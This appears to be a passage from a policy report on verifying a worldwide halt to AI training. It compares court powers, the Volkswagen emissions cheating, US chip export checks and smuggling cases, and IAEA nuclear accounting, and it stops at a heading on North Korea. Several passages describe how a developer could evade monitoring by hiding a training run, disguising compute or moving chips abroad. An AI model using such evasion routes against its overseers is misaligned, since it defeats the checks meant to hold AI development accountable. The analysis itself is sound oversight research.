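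Chinese police rules from 2018 also let officers enter the offices and machine rooms of internet companies, including data centres, to inspect their security. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies to cooperate with inspections and keep network logs for at least six months. These logs might show large transfers of data, but the law doesn't explicitly require companies to record which models their chips have trained.

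Chinese regulators used these powers together against Didi, a ride-hailing company, in a case about personal data and national security, not AI training. In July 2021 the CAC stopped Didi from registering new users and ordered app stores to remove its app. Officials from seven government departments then inspected the company on site. A year later the CAC fined Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), more than 4% of its 2021 revenue.

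China also has a rule that can stop research before launch. Its 2023 trial measures on ethics review require expert review of certain sensitive AI projects, including systems that could mobilise public opinion, and allow an ethics committee to suspend or end a project it has approved. The institution doing the research normally sets up the committee, so this review resembles the internal controls in American companies more than an outside inspection.

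The CAC is both a state regulator and an office of the Communist Party. It serves a commission that Xi Jinping chairs, and the same leadership wants China to lead in AI, so the CAC isn't independent of the state's interest in the technology. In 2021 a company backed by a CAC-linked fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to name a director. These ties can strengthen control over a developer, because the party doesn't need to win a court case first. But the body certifying a halt would also answer to the leaders who had decided whether China should observe one.

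### Fines against revenue

The American state penalties are small even for the smallest company they cover. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue for a developer earning $500 million. For a developer earning $50 billion, roughly the scale of the largest American developers in 2026, it is about half an hour's revenue. A prosecutor could seek several penalties at once, but would have to show several violations.

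Obeying a halt can cost much more than the fine. Suppose a developer has 10,000 AI chips that rent for $2 an hour each, and has no other use for them during the halt. Leaving them idle costs $480,000 a day, so after a week the developer has lost more than the largest single penalty in Illinois. It also risks falling behind a competitor. A manager who considered only money would have little reason to obey if the alternative were a state fine.

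A European fine is large enough to affect that decision. Three per cent of $50 billion in annual revenue is $1.5 billion, or 11 days' worth, and withdrawing a product from the European market could cost more. An American court can go further by fining a company for contempt every day until it obeys, with no fixed limit on the fines. In China, suspending a company's services is likely to hurt it more than the ordinary fines for failing to cooperate, as happened with Didi.

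### An example of a court-ordered halt

Suppose the FTC persuades a federal court to order an American developer to stop training for 90 days, while it keeps serving its existing models to customers. The order defines training to include reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, which avoids the ambiguity in OpenAI's September announcement. The developer says it rents all its chips from two cloud companies, but it has moved one reinforcement learning run to a third, which it pays through a subsidiary.

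The developer must first preserve its records. Companies automatically delete many computing logs after days or weeks, so the order has to stop deletion immediately. The order covers logs of each computing job, code changes, staff messages and door-entry records. The court also has an expert record a cryptographic fingerprint of each model, a short code that changes if any of the model's numbers change. This gives investigators a dated baseline. Destroying records after this point would be a crime and evidence of guilt.

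The FTC then demands contracts, bills, chip allocations and power readings from the two cloud companies, which have their own legal reasons to answer truthfully. Their records match the developer's. But the subsidiary's accounts show payments of $6 million a month to the third compute provider. At $2 per chip-hour, this buys 3 million chip-hours, enough to run about 4,200 chips continuously for 30 days. The payments prove that the developer concealed computing capacity, but do not yet prove that it used that capacity for training.

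A site visit can show what the chips were used for. Federal court rules allow an order to inspect, photograph and test property that a party to the case controls, and a subpoena can require a company outside the case to allow an inspection of its premises. An expert visits the third provider's data centre, counts the chips and copies the stored files, which include copies of a model that the software saved at intervals. The fingerprints of these saved copies differ from the baseline and from one another, so the numbers in the model have changed since the order, which inference alone would not have caused.

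Investigators still need to know who was responsible. Court rules require the developer to name a representative to testify on its behalf, and that person must prepare by finding out what the company knows. Individual engineers testify separately. One says the jobs were tests of a finished model, and another says her manager told her to continue the run and keep it out of the usual reporting system. Engineers can refuse to answer if the answer might incriminate them, but prosecutors can obtain immunity for a witness in return for testimony. The company has no equivalent right to withhold its documents.

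The court can now fine the developer daily until it stops the run. Prosecutors can also investigate possible crimes, including false statements, perjury, destruction of records and deliberate defiance of the order. If they have probable cause, a judge can issue a search warrant for phones and offices without advance notice to the company. A manager facing prison may cooperate and reveal who approved the plan. A trial also makes some of the evidence public and lets defence lawyers challenge it, which could persuade people who would not have trusted the FTC's word. But a trial may not finish until years after the 90-day halt ends.

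This example depends on a payment that investigators could trace. If an unrelated company had paid for the chips, or the developer had bought them secretly, the first two providers' records would have looked just as complete. Volkswagen deceived regulators for years even though the regulators had broad legal powers and could test its cars. Such an order works best when somebody already suspects a particular company and knows where to begin.

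### National security and military exemptions

Each jurisdiction treats some government work differently from commercial AI. The three American state laws exclude lawful federal activity from their definition of catastrophic risk and let developers redact published documents to protect national security. Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private company provides them. China's Data Security Law leaves the rules on military data to the Central Military Commission. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's assessment does not cover military AI.

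A military exemption can weaken a halt because the same training can have both commercial and military uses. A developer might continue a run under a defence contract and later use what it learned in a commercial model. A regulator would need to know what the contract covered and whether the company kept the projects apart, but its staff might not be allowed to find out. In an American court, the government can also ask a judge to exclude evidence whose disclosure would harm national security. The regulator's report might then be accurate for commercial work but omit the training that most concerned a rival government.

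To close this gap domestically, a country would need officials with security clearance and a legal right to examine military projects. These officials could report to a committee of the national legislature, but they could not show classified records to another government.

### Training moved abroad

A developer could also move its training to another country. New York's law applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, and Illinois's filing rule has similar terms. The EU Act can apply to a foreign company that sells a model in Europe, but not to one that keeps the model for its own use elsewhere.

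A federal court order reaches further, because the court can forbid a company under its authority to train AI anywhere in the world and punish it in the United States if it disobeys. The court can also demand records that the company controls abroad. But if the company rents chips from an independent foreign provider, that provider may have no American office or assets, and so little reason to comply.

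Article 36 of China's Data Security Law requires organisations in China to get official approval before they give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency. A provider in China could therefore be punished there for obeying an American demand without that approval, and American officials could not enter its data centre without the Chinese government's consent.

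## Volkswagen and the regulators who missed its emissions software

The German carmaker Volkswagen (VW) sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States between 2009 and 2015 with software that cheated on emissions tests. American regulators could test the cars, demand explanations and refuse permission to sell them, but they missed the software for about six years.

### How the cars passed

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form smog. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cut the permitted amount by more than 90% from model year 2007, as Yacobucci (2015) explains in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, a briefing for Congress. VW managers concluded that their engineers could not build a diesel that met the new limit and sold well.

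A carmaker needed an EPA certificate for each model year before it could sell a car, and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) issued its own certificates. The carmaker tested the car itself, on rollers in a laboratory, following a driving pattern the EPA had published. It sent in the results with a signed statement and a description of anything in the car that could alter the emissions controls. VW admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* that regulators had issued the certificates based on what its employees told them.

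Makers also had to test cars after production, and the EPA tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. Neither check revealed a problem with VW's cars, and more tests of the same kind would not have helped, because the software recognised the standard driving pattern and ran the emissions controls at full strength only during the test. The EPA had reason to look for such a trick, because since the 1970s it had accused several makers, including VW in 1973, of using "defeat devices" that weaken a car's emissions controls.

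Many people at VW knew about the software. Engineers objected to it in 2006, and a manager told them to carry on and not get caught. In 2012, after parts failed in some cars, engineers explained the software to two other managers, who told them to destroy the document they had used. No employee revealed the software to American regulators until August 2015, more than nine years after the scheme began. Having many witnesses may therefore do little to expose a hidden training run if managers can keep them loyal or afraid.

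### The road test

The first lead came from a study of diesel emissions that was not aimed at VW. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to know why some European diesels passed their tests but polluted far more on the road. It commissioned West Virginia University to measure diesels sold in the United States. The university's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019), put the funding at about $69,000 and noted that "serendipity played a major role".

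Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on five Californian routes, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). One car also travelled nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. On the five routes, the first car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for NOx and the second 5 to 20 times. The third stayed at or below the limit except on the mountain route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the first two as VWs, and Yacobucci identifies the third as a BMW.

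CARB's laboratory also ran the standard test on the two VWs, and both passed, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre against a limit of about 0.043. The difference between the laboratory and road results was the evidence that something was wrong. A short road test could have missed it, because the VW on the long trip averaged six times the limit but fell below it on flat stretches at a steady motorway speed.

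Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned that three cars were too few to support conclusions about a whole type of vehicle or technology. Their measurements revealed a discrepancy, which regulators then had to get VW to explain.

### Eighteen months of false answers

VW employees learned of the results in March 2014, two months before the final report. Managers decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. By the end of April, one of them had seen a presentation on the fines per car that VW could face if regulators discovered the software.

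CARB worked with the EPA, tested the cars itself and asked VW increasingly specific questions. VW staff blamed driving patterns and technical faults, and offered repairs without mentioning the real cause. In 2014 they presented a software update as an improvement, although it also helped the cars recognise tests more reliably.

VW gave CARB a false answer even when the regulator already suspected the company and asked it directly. In January 2015, CARB told VW that it would not approve the group's larger, 3-litre diesels for 2016 until VW's subsidiary Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi employees gave that assurance on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day, although they also contained a defeat device.

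The regulators also threatened to withhold approval from VW's other 2016 diesels. VW managers approved a script that would have continued the concealment at a meeting with CARB on 19 August 2015. One employee disobeyed and told officials that some cars treated emissions differently during a test. VW admitted to the defeat device on 3 September, and the regulators publicly announced the violations and their investigations on 18 September (California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). The threat to VW's sales probably mattered, but the confession also depended on one employee ignoring instructions.

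Admitting to the software did not stop VW staff from obstructing the investigation. Before an order to preserve documents took effect at headquarters on 1 September, a company lawyer suggested that engineers "check" their files, and several understood this as advice to delete them. About 40 VW and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, though VW later recovered many of them. Similar deletions during a training halt could destroy the only record of a training run that had already ended.

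### The punishment

VW pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars by means of false statements. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil settlements of $1.5 billion, on top of earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion. These total about $20 billion, whereas the largest single penalty in the American state AI laws is $3 million. The court also put VW on probation for three years under an independent monitor. VW proposed candidates, but prosecutors chose the monitor and could reject all of VW's candidates.

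James Liang, an engineer, received 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine, a harsher sentence than prosecutors had requested (Los Angeles Times, *Volkswagen engineer gets prison term and $200,000 fine in emissions-cheating case*, 2017). Oliver Schmidt, who had run VW's American environmental office, received seven years and a $400,000 fine (Davies, *A Volkswagen Executive Got a 7-Year Sentence*, 2017).

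American prosecutors indicted Schmidt and five colleagues in January 2017, but officers could arrest only Schmidt, who was visiting Miami. The other five lived in Germany, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen*. In May 2025, nearly ten years after the American announcement, a German court convicted four former managers, including Jens Hadler, who was one of those five and received a sentence of four and a half years (Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025)). The verdicts were not yet final.

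### The German regulator

VW's home regulator is the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), Germany's motor transport authority. Members of parliament explained in the Bundestag's *Abgaskontrollen von Kraftfahrzeugen* (2017) ("Emissions checks on motor vehicles") that a German maker had its cars checked by a state-recognised testing service and then applied to the KBA for approval. Yacobucci notes that the European system relied more than the American one on government testing before sale. But European emissions standards applied only when a car was produced, and the rules did not provide for later checks like the EPA's.

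A European Parliament inquiry concluded that the European Commission and member states had known for more than a decade that diesels polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. Yet no national authority suspected or looked for defeat devices, according to L24's *MEPs urge EU Commission and member states to clean up their act*. The authorities ran only the standard approval tests.

Road measurements of European cars also existed before the scandal. In October 2014 the ICCT (2014) published results from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips. Outside organisations had supplied the European data, and all but one of them had a stake in a Commission working group on road tests. American regulators had also missed the software for years, but they pressed VW for an explanation once they had road measurements.

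After the American announcement, the German government set up a commission of inquiry and told the KBA to retest German and foreign makes, according to an answer it gave to the Bundestag (2015). By mid-October the KBA had sent other European authorities a second note about VW. In January 2016 it cleared the first repair, for 2-litre Amarok pickups. Members of the Bundestag later asked why the commission had passed the VW Touareg without a closer examination, although American prosecutors listed the 3-litre Touareg among the cheating cars. Their question was not proof that the European version cheated in the same way.

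Regulators may go easy on companies that their own country depends on, which is known as home-regulator bias. Germany had reasons to protect VW, which is one of the country's largest employers and in which the state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of the voting rights. But bias does not explain everything, because regulators in other EU countries also failed to look for the software, including those with no large carmaker to protect. Home regulators can also act against their own industry, as the EPA has done with American makers such as General Motors, Ford and Caterpillar.

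The inquiry's co-rapporteur Gerben-Jan Gerbrandy, quoted by EUbusiness, blamed "undue delays in decision-making, negligence and maladministration". He was describing failures across Europe, not a German plan to shield VW. A foreign government that relied on German approval would have been wrong whether the cause was negligence or deliberate protection. Similarly, in an AI halt, a rival government could not easily tell whether the home regulator had looked and found nothing or had not looked.

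### Compulsion and detection in a training halt

American regulators had the power to refuse VW's certificates from the start, but it helped them against the cheating only after West Virginia University gave them a reason to question the company. Regulators use compulsion to make a company answer, hand over evidence or accept a punishment, but they need detection to give them a reason to use those powers against a particular company. The AI laws in the United States, the European Union and China mostly provide compulsion. A regulator that received only a developer's own account of its chips and training runs would be in the same position as the EPA before 2014.

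For a training halt, the equivalent of the road test would be a measurement that the developer does not control and cannot predict. Electricity readings from the grid company, a cloud provider's bills or an unannounced visit might serve. A developer that knows exactly how a monitor recognises training can disguise it, much as VW prepared for a published driving pattern. A week after the VW announcement, the EPA told carmakers that it might require more tests to find defeat devices. The 2017 settlement also required VW to test its cars with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed it.

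Speed would be a problem even with a good lead. VW held out for about 18 months after regulators began asking questions, six times as long as a 90-day halt. The prison sentences and $20 billion bill that followed might still deter other companies from cheating.

The American regulators also had power over VW because it wanted to sell cars in their country. Foreign regulators may lack that power over an AI developer. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, do not offer their services in China, so Chinese officials could not threaten to shut them out of the market. The European Commission could make that threat only to developers that sell in Europe.

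The greatest difference is access to the evidence. A university team with a small budget could drive a VW on public roads without the company's permission, and regulators could buy one and take it apart. Hundreds of thousands of similar cars were in use, so anybody who doubted the results could test another. A regulator cannot buy the cluster of chips on which a developer trains its models, and inspectors need permission or a legal order to enter the building and examine it. Researchers can buy access to a finished model, but testing it would not show whether the developer was training a successor.

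VW also hid its cheating in cars it had declared to regulators, so the researchers knew which machines to measure. A regulator looking for a secret cluster might not know which town to search.

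## American officials checking AI chips in other countries

Officials from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already travel abroad to check what happened to American technology, including AI chips. BIS is the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, which are rules on who may receive sensitive goods and how they may use them. *Improving Export Controls Enforcement* (Kurland, 2024), a senior BIS official's testimony to the Senate, says that BIS agents in the United States can inspect goods, issue subpoenas and arrest suspects. Abroad, BIS officers depend on the host government's consent and on the company's wish to keep buying American goods.

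### How an end-use check works

An exporter needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send advanced AI chips to China, and the bureau can attach conditions. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to export chips such as Nvidia's H200. According to the text in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and the recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. The first official confirmation that H200s had begun shipping to China came at a BIS budget hearing in July 2026, Legis1 reports.

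An end-use check is a visit to find out whether a foreign buyer is genuine and follows the rules. BIS does a few of these checks before it grants a licence and most after the goods have shipped. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers controls on Russia and Belarus, describes five steps.

1. A specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence for risky shipments and proposes checks to a supervisor.
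2. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer arranges a date through the US embassy.
3. The officer visits the place where the goods ended up, looks for them and collects evidence such as photographs and invoices.
4. The specialist recommends a rating and a supervisor decides. "Favourable" means that the buyer complies, and "unfavourable" means that there are signs of a violation. "Unverified" means that the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused entry or had no office at its address.
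5. After an unfavourable rating, the specialist opens an investigative lead. After either bad rating, the specialist puts the company on a watch list, so that its future licence applications get closer scrutiny.

Each check covers one export transaction. Suppose a data centre bought 8,000 AI chips in four shipments of 2,000. An officer checking one shipment would ask to see those 2,000 chips, and unless the officer compared serial numbers, the company could show chips from another shipment instead. The visit would not show how many chips were in the whole building or what they were computing.

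Advance notice also gives a dishonest company time to bring chips back from another site for the inspection, or to move away chips it should not have.

### China's consent

Under a 2004 understanding, China's Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits and its officials normally attend. Kurland says that by October 2022, the Chinese government had gone more than two years without allowing a check.

BIS responded by giving foreign governments 60 days to enable a check on a company after it requests one. If a government misses that deadline, BIS may put the company on its Unverified List, which means extra paperwork and the loss of some exemptions from licensing. After another 60 days without a completed check, BIS may move the company to the Entity List, which effectively restricts its access to American technology. In 2023 BIS put 31 parties in China on the Unverified List because they had not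 scheduled checks in time. It completed more than 130 checks in China in the year after it announced the policy.

The threat worked on companies that wanted American goods, even though the ministry, not the companies, had held up the visits. It would do little to a company that was already on the Entity List or that bought only Chinese chips. The two deadlines add up to 120 days, so a company could avoid inspection for an entire 90-day training halt before BIS applied the harsher penalty.

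### Officers, checks and failures

BIS had 11 export control officers abroad in January 2024, including two in Beijing and one in Hong Kong. It had 12 in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). By July 2026 it had 25 enforcement officials abroad and wanted 65, its head told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026). He described his enforcement resources as "spread too thin".

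The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, which ended in September. Officers posted abroad did about 88% of them. There were around a dozen of these officers, so they averaged roughly 135 checks each, or more than two a week, on goods ranging from chips to machine tools.

The inspector general reported 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Officials rated 38 of them (6%) unfavourable, meaning there were signs of a violation, and 94 (14%) unverified, meaning the check was incomplete. Specialists had picked these shipments because they looked risky, so both rates are probably lower for all exports. In a training halt, a rival government would have to decide how to interpret an incomplete check.

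American officials check few exports to China. A second report, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), counts 62 post-shipment checks for China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2022, 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024. The 2024 figure is about one check for every 10,000 exports. BIS has reasonably objected to comparisons of this kind because many American exports fall outside its authority or pose little risk.

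The auditors' other findings are harder to dismiss because they concern shipments that BIS itself chose to check. Of 642 checks over five years, 99 were still open, and 23 of those had never taken place. BIS managers learned of this only from the audit. BIS disputed the conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate but accepted both recommendations for better supervision.

Poor records would also make the results hard to defend to outsiders, because a foreign government would have little to examine. In the Russia audit, the inspector general's staff reviewed 157 checks and found that 111 had no supporting documents in the central system. For seven of these, the specialists could not find any documents at all, not even the officer's own report.

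### Chip smuggling

Prosecutors have described diversions far larger than a few visiting officers could be expected to catch. In March 2026 they charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. The charges are still allegations. BIS agents helped lead the investigation. If each server held eight AI chips and cost $300,000, the servers would hold about 67,000 chips, several times as many as a developer would need to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a few weeks.

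Commerce Department officials (2026) also pointed Congress to indictments in Texas and Florida. In the Texas case, the company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in 2025 over at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips they had exported or tried to export. Agents seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. Prosecutors said workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, so anyone counting chips during a halt would need to check more than the label.

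The Florida indictment, also from 2025, accuses four people of sending 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Agents stopped two later shipments, one carrying ten supercomputers with H100s and the other carrying 50 H200s.

A visit abroad helped prosecutors in a California case. In August 2025 they charged two people with shipping tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips through Singapore and Malaysia. According to the criminal complaint, an American export control officer in Singapore could not confirm that one order had arrived and found no such customer at the address. Such a visit can expose a false buyer but does not show where the chips went.

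The government reportedly also hid tracking devices in some AI chip shipments, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The devices can reveal a route that no company declared, but only for shipments that officials already suspected and could reach before departure.

### The November 2026 export rule

Export controls long applied mainly to shipments, so a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them in a Southeast Asian data centre. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that the licence requirement applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in any country (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). The requirement did not stop an unrelated data centre from renting its chips to Chinese companies.

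Pressure for a stricter rule grew in the autumn because of Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia that had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports about his alleged ties to one of its former executives.

BIS announced the new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. They do not need one if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the transaction.

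A second part, which applies worldwide, requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the combined computing power of about 750 H100s. At peak speed, 750 H100s would take around five months to perform 10^25 operations. A customer could stay under the limit at each of several unconnected data centres, but would then struggle to use all the chips for one large training run.

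Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, or risk losing future supplies. They also have to find out who owns or controls their customers. This leaves much of the checking to sellers and landlords, who have a commercial reason not to be thorough. Knowing who owns a customer also does not show whether that customer is training a model or running one.

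The rule also puts pressure on host governments. BIS will judge licence applications partly by how well a country's export controls work and how much it cooperates on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. The Commerce Department may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Shortly before the announcement, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These records might be more useful to a checker than occasional visits by American officers, because the Malaysian government can demand them from every data centre in the country.

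There is a practical reason for exempting American companies: American courts have jurisdiction over the parent company. But the exemption lets an American developer fill a data centre in Malaysia with AI chips without the licence that a Malaysian company would need. During a worldwide halt, other governments would have the least information about the overseas sites of the companies that worried them most, unless Washington shared the exporters' reports.

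China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect, the Chinese account did not mention chips, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a compilation of press reports. China could retaliate most strongly through trade, for example by reinstating its suspended ban on exports of gallium and other minerals to the United States.

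### Chips that report their location

A chip can help prove where it is by answering a coded message from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

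The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. Morrison Foerster's list of the changes in the November 2026 rule includes no such requirement. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location software, but customers choose whether to install it.

Even compulsory reporting would leave gaps. If an owner disconnects a chip, it stops reporting, and officials would have to find out whether it had broken, been moved or gone into a private cluster. A chip that reports correctly from a Malaysian data centre may still be training a model for a customer in another country.

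### Export controls during a training halt

Export controls would partly help with two of the six checking tasks. Sales records and end-use checks would give an inspector a starting list of declared chips, but not the ones China makes for itself. Smuggling investigations would uncover some undeclared stocks. But the investigators look for goods that went to the wrong buyer, so they would have no reason to open a case over a secret training run on legally bought chips.

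The United States can also punish a foreign company by cutting off its supplies, which is useful if the company still needs American chips. Once BIS has used that penalty, the company has less to lose by refusing inspectors, and China has more reason to build its own chips. Washington and Beijing also bargain over export controls in trade talks, so a president could loosen them in return for a concession unrelated to the halt.

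The Chinese government could reasonably object to relying on BIS findings, because the bureau's job is to protect American national security, partly by keeping advanced chips from China. American officers can ask to count American chips in Shanghai, but Chinese officials have no equivalent right to count chips in Texas. China's export control law lets its commerce ministry check who uses Chinese goods abroad, but that doesn't cover Nvidia chips in an American data centre. A treaty to track every chip, as some have proposed, would have to bind both countries. China could demand access to American data centres in exchange for letting American officers in, but neither BIS nor the Chinese ministry could grant it through export licences.

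## Nuclear accounts checked by international inspectors

American export control officers visit foreign companies on behalf of one government, while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna work for an organisation whose members include most of the countries they inspect. IAEA inspectors have checked governments' reports about nuclear material for more than sixty years, and several governments have deceived them.

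Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, five countries may keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. All other members promise not to acquire them and must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which obliges them to report their nuclear material and admit IAEA inspectors. As Madden explains in *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role*, safeguards are technical measures for verifying that nobody diverts this material from peaceful work to weapons. Uranium can fuel a power station or, after further processing, a bomb, so inspectors have to check what a country does with material it may legally own. A training halt that allowed inference would present a similar problem with AI chips.

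### How the accounts work

The operator of each nuclear plant records how much nuclear material it holds, receives and sends away. A national authority collects these records and reports them to the IAEA. Its first report lists all the nuclear material in the country. After that, it reports changes as they occur and the results of a full stocktake, which usually happens once a year. The authority also describes each plant's layout, so that inspectors know where material can enter and leave.

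Inspectors visit the plant and compare the records with what they find. They weigh containers, measure the radiation from them and send small samples to the IAEA's laboratories near Vienna. Between visits, cameras record movements and seals show whether anyone has opened a container, so inspectors don't have to measure everything again each time. The IAEA can also compare one country's record of an export with the importing country's record.

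How often inspectors need to check nuclear material depends on how quickly a country could turn it into a weapon. The IAEA assumes that 8 kg of plutonium could be enough for one bomb, as could highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. It aims to detect the diversion of unused highly enriched uranium within one month, and of the low-enriched uranium in most power station fuel within a year. In a November 2025 report on Iran, the IAEA (2025) warned that its assurances weaken the longer it cannot verify the country's stock of highly enriched uranium.

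### A worked account

At each stocktake, inspectors calculate the difference between the material that should be there and the material that is:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 120.0 kg of plutonium, receives 80.0 kg and ships out 75.0 kg. It should have 125.0 kg left. The stocktake finds 124.2 kg, so 0.8 kg is unaccounted for.

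The missing 0.8 kg may have been stolen, but some of it may be stuck in pipes or filters, or a clerk may have written down a wrong weight. Every measurement also has a small error. If the typical error in the whole calculation (its standard deviation) is 0.5 kg, measurement errors alone would produce a shortfall of 0.8 kg or more in about one of every 18 years without theft. Inspectors would ask questions, but could not accuse the plant of theft on this evidence.

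A shortfall that recurs is stronger evidence. If the same plant recorded a shortfall of 0.8 kg every year for ten years, the total would be 8 kg, enough for a bomb. Random errors would partly cancel out, and the typical error in the ten-year total would be at most about 1.6 kg, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation. A scale that always reads slightly wrong could still cause the shortfall, so inspectors would have to check the instruments before accusing anybody.

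The errors matter most at large plants. A plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, ten times the amount needed for one bomb. In 2003 the Japanese government said its Tokai plant had produced 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than calculations had predicted. It later cut the figure to 59 kg, mainly by revising its estimates of how much had gone into waste or decayed. Nobody showed that any plutonium had gone into weapons, but the accounts alone could not have ruled it out.

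A result of zero does not prove honesty either, because an operator could remove 8 kg and report a closing stock that still included it. Inspectors therefore choose some containers at random and measure the contents themselves. Suppose the stock is in 100 cans of 2 kg each, and the operator has emptied four and refilled them with something else. An inspector who measures 44 cans has about a 91% chance of finding at least one of the four. The method covers only cans that the operator has shown to the inspector, so it would not detect a second stock in another building.

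### Inspections, staff and budget

The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verification visits in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought over 2,800 commercial satellite images. The visits covered more than 1,400 sites in 190 countries, according to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* ("The atomic agency reveals the world's nuclear accounts").

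According to Nuclear Engineering International, inspectors spent over 14,000 days at sites in 2023, or between four and five days per visit. In the early 2020s the IAEA's safeguards department had roughly 900 staff, about a third of them inspectors, and a regular budget of around €150 million a year, which some countries supplemented with voluntary contributions. The regular budget is small by the standards of the AI industry, since renting 10,000 AI chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $175 million.

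### Iraq: a secret programme beside the inspected one

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and reported a small research programme, mainly at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. IAEA inspectors visited about twice a year, counted the fuel for the research reactors and correctly found that none was missing. From the early 1980s, however, Iraq was also secretly trying to enrich uranium. It did some of this work in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not routinely enter, and it built large plants for it elsewhere.

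The secret came out only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The United Nations Security Council, which can impose binding demands on countries, ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons work and let inspectors go anywhere. Iraq at first denied having a nuclear weapons programme, but a defector described the enrichment machines, and American satellite pictures helped inspectors find where Iraq had moved them. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away from a military site near Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July, about nine years after starting it.

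Iraq also planned to make a bomb from material it had declared. In 1995 it admitted that, after invading Kuwait in August 1990, it had begun preparing to take uranium from the inspected reactor fuel and make a single bomb. It hoped to finish before inspectors could expose the plan and other countries could respond, but bombing during the Gulf War stopped the work. If the project had gone to schedule, a gap of several months between inspections would have been a serious weakness.

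### North Korea: a false first report

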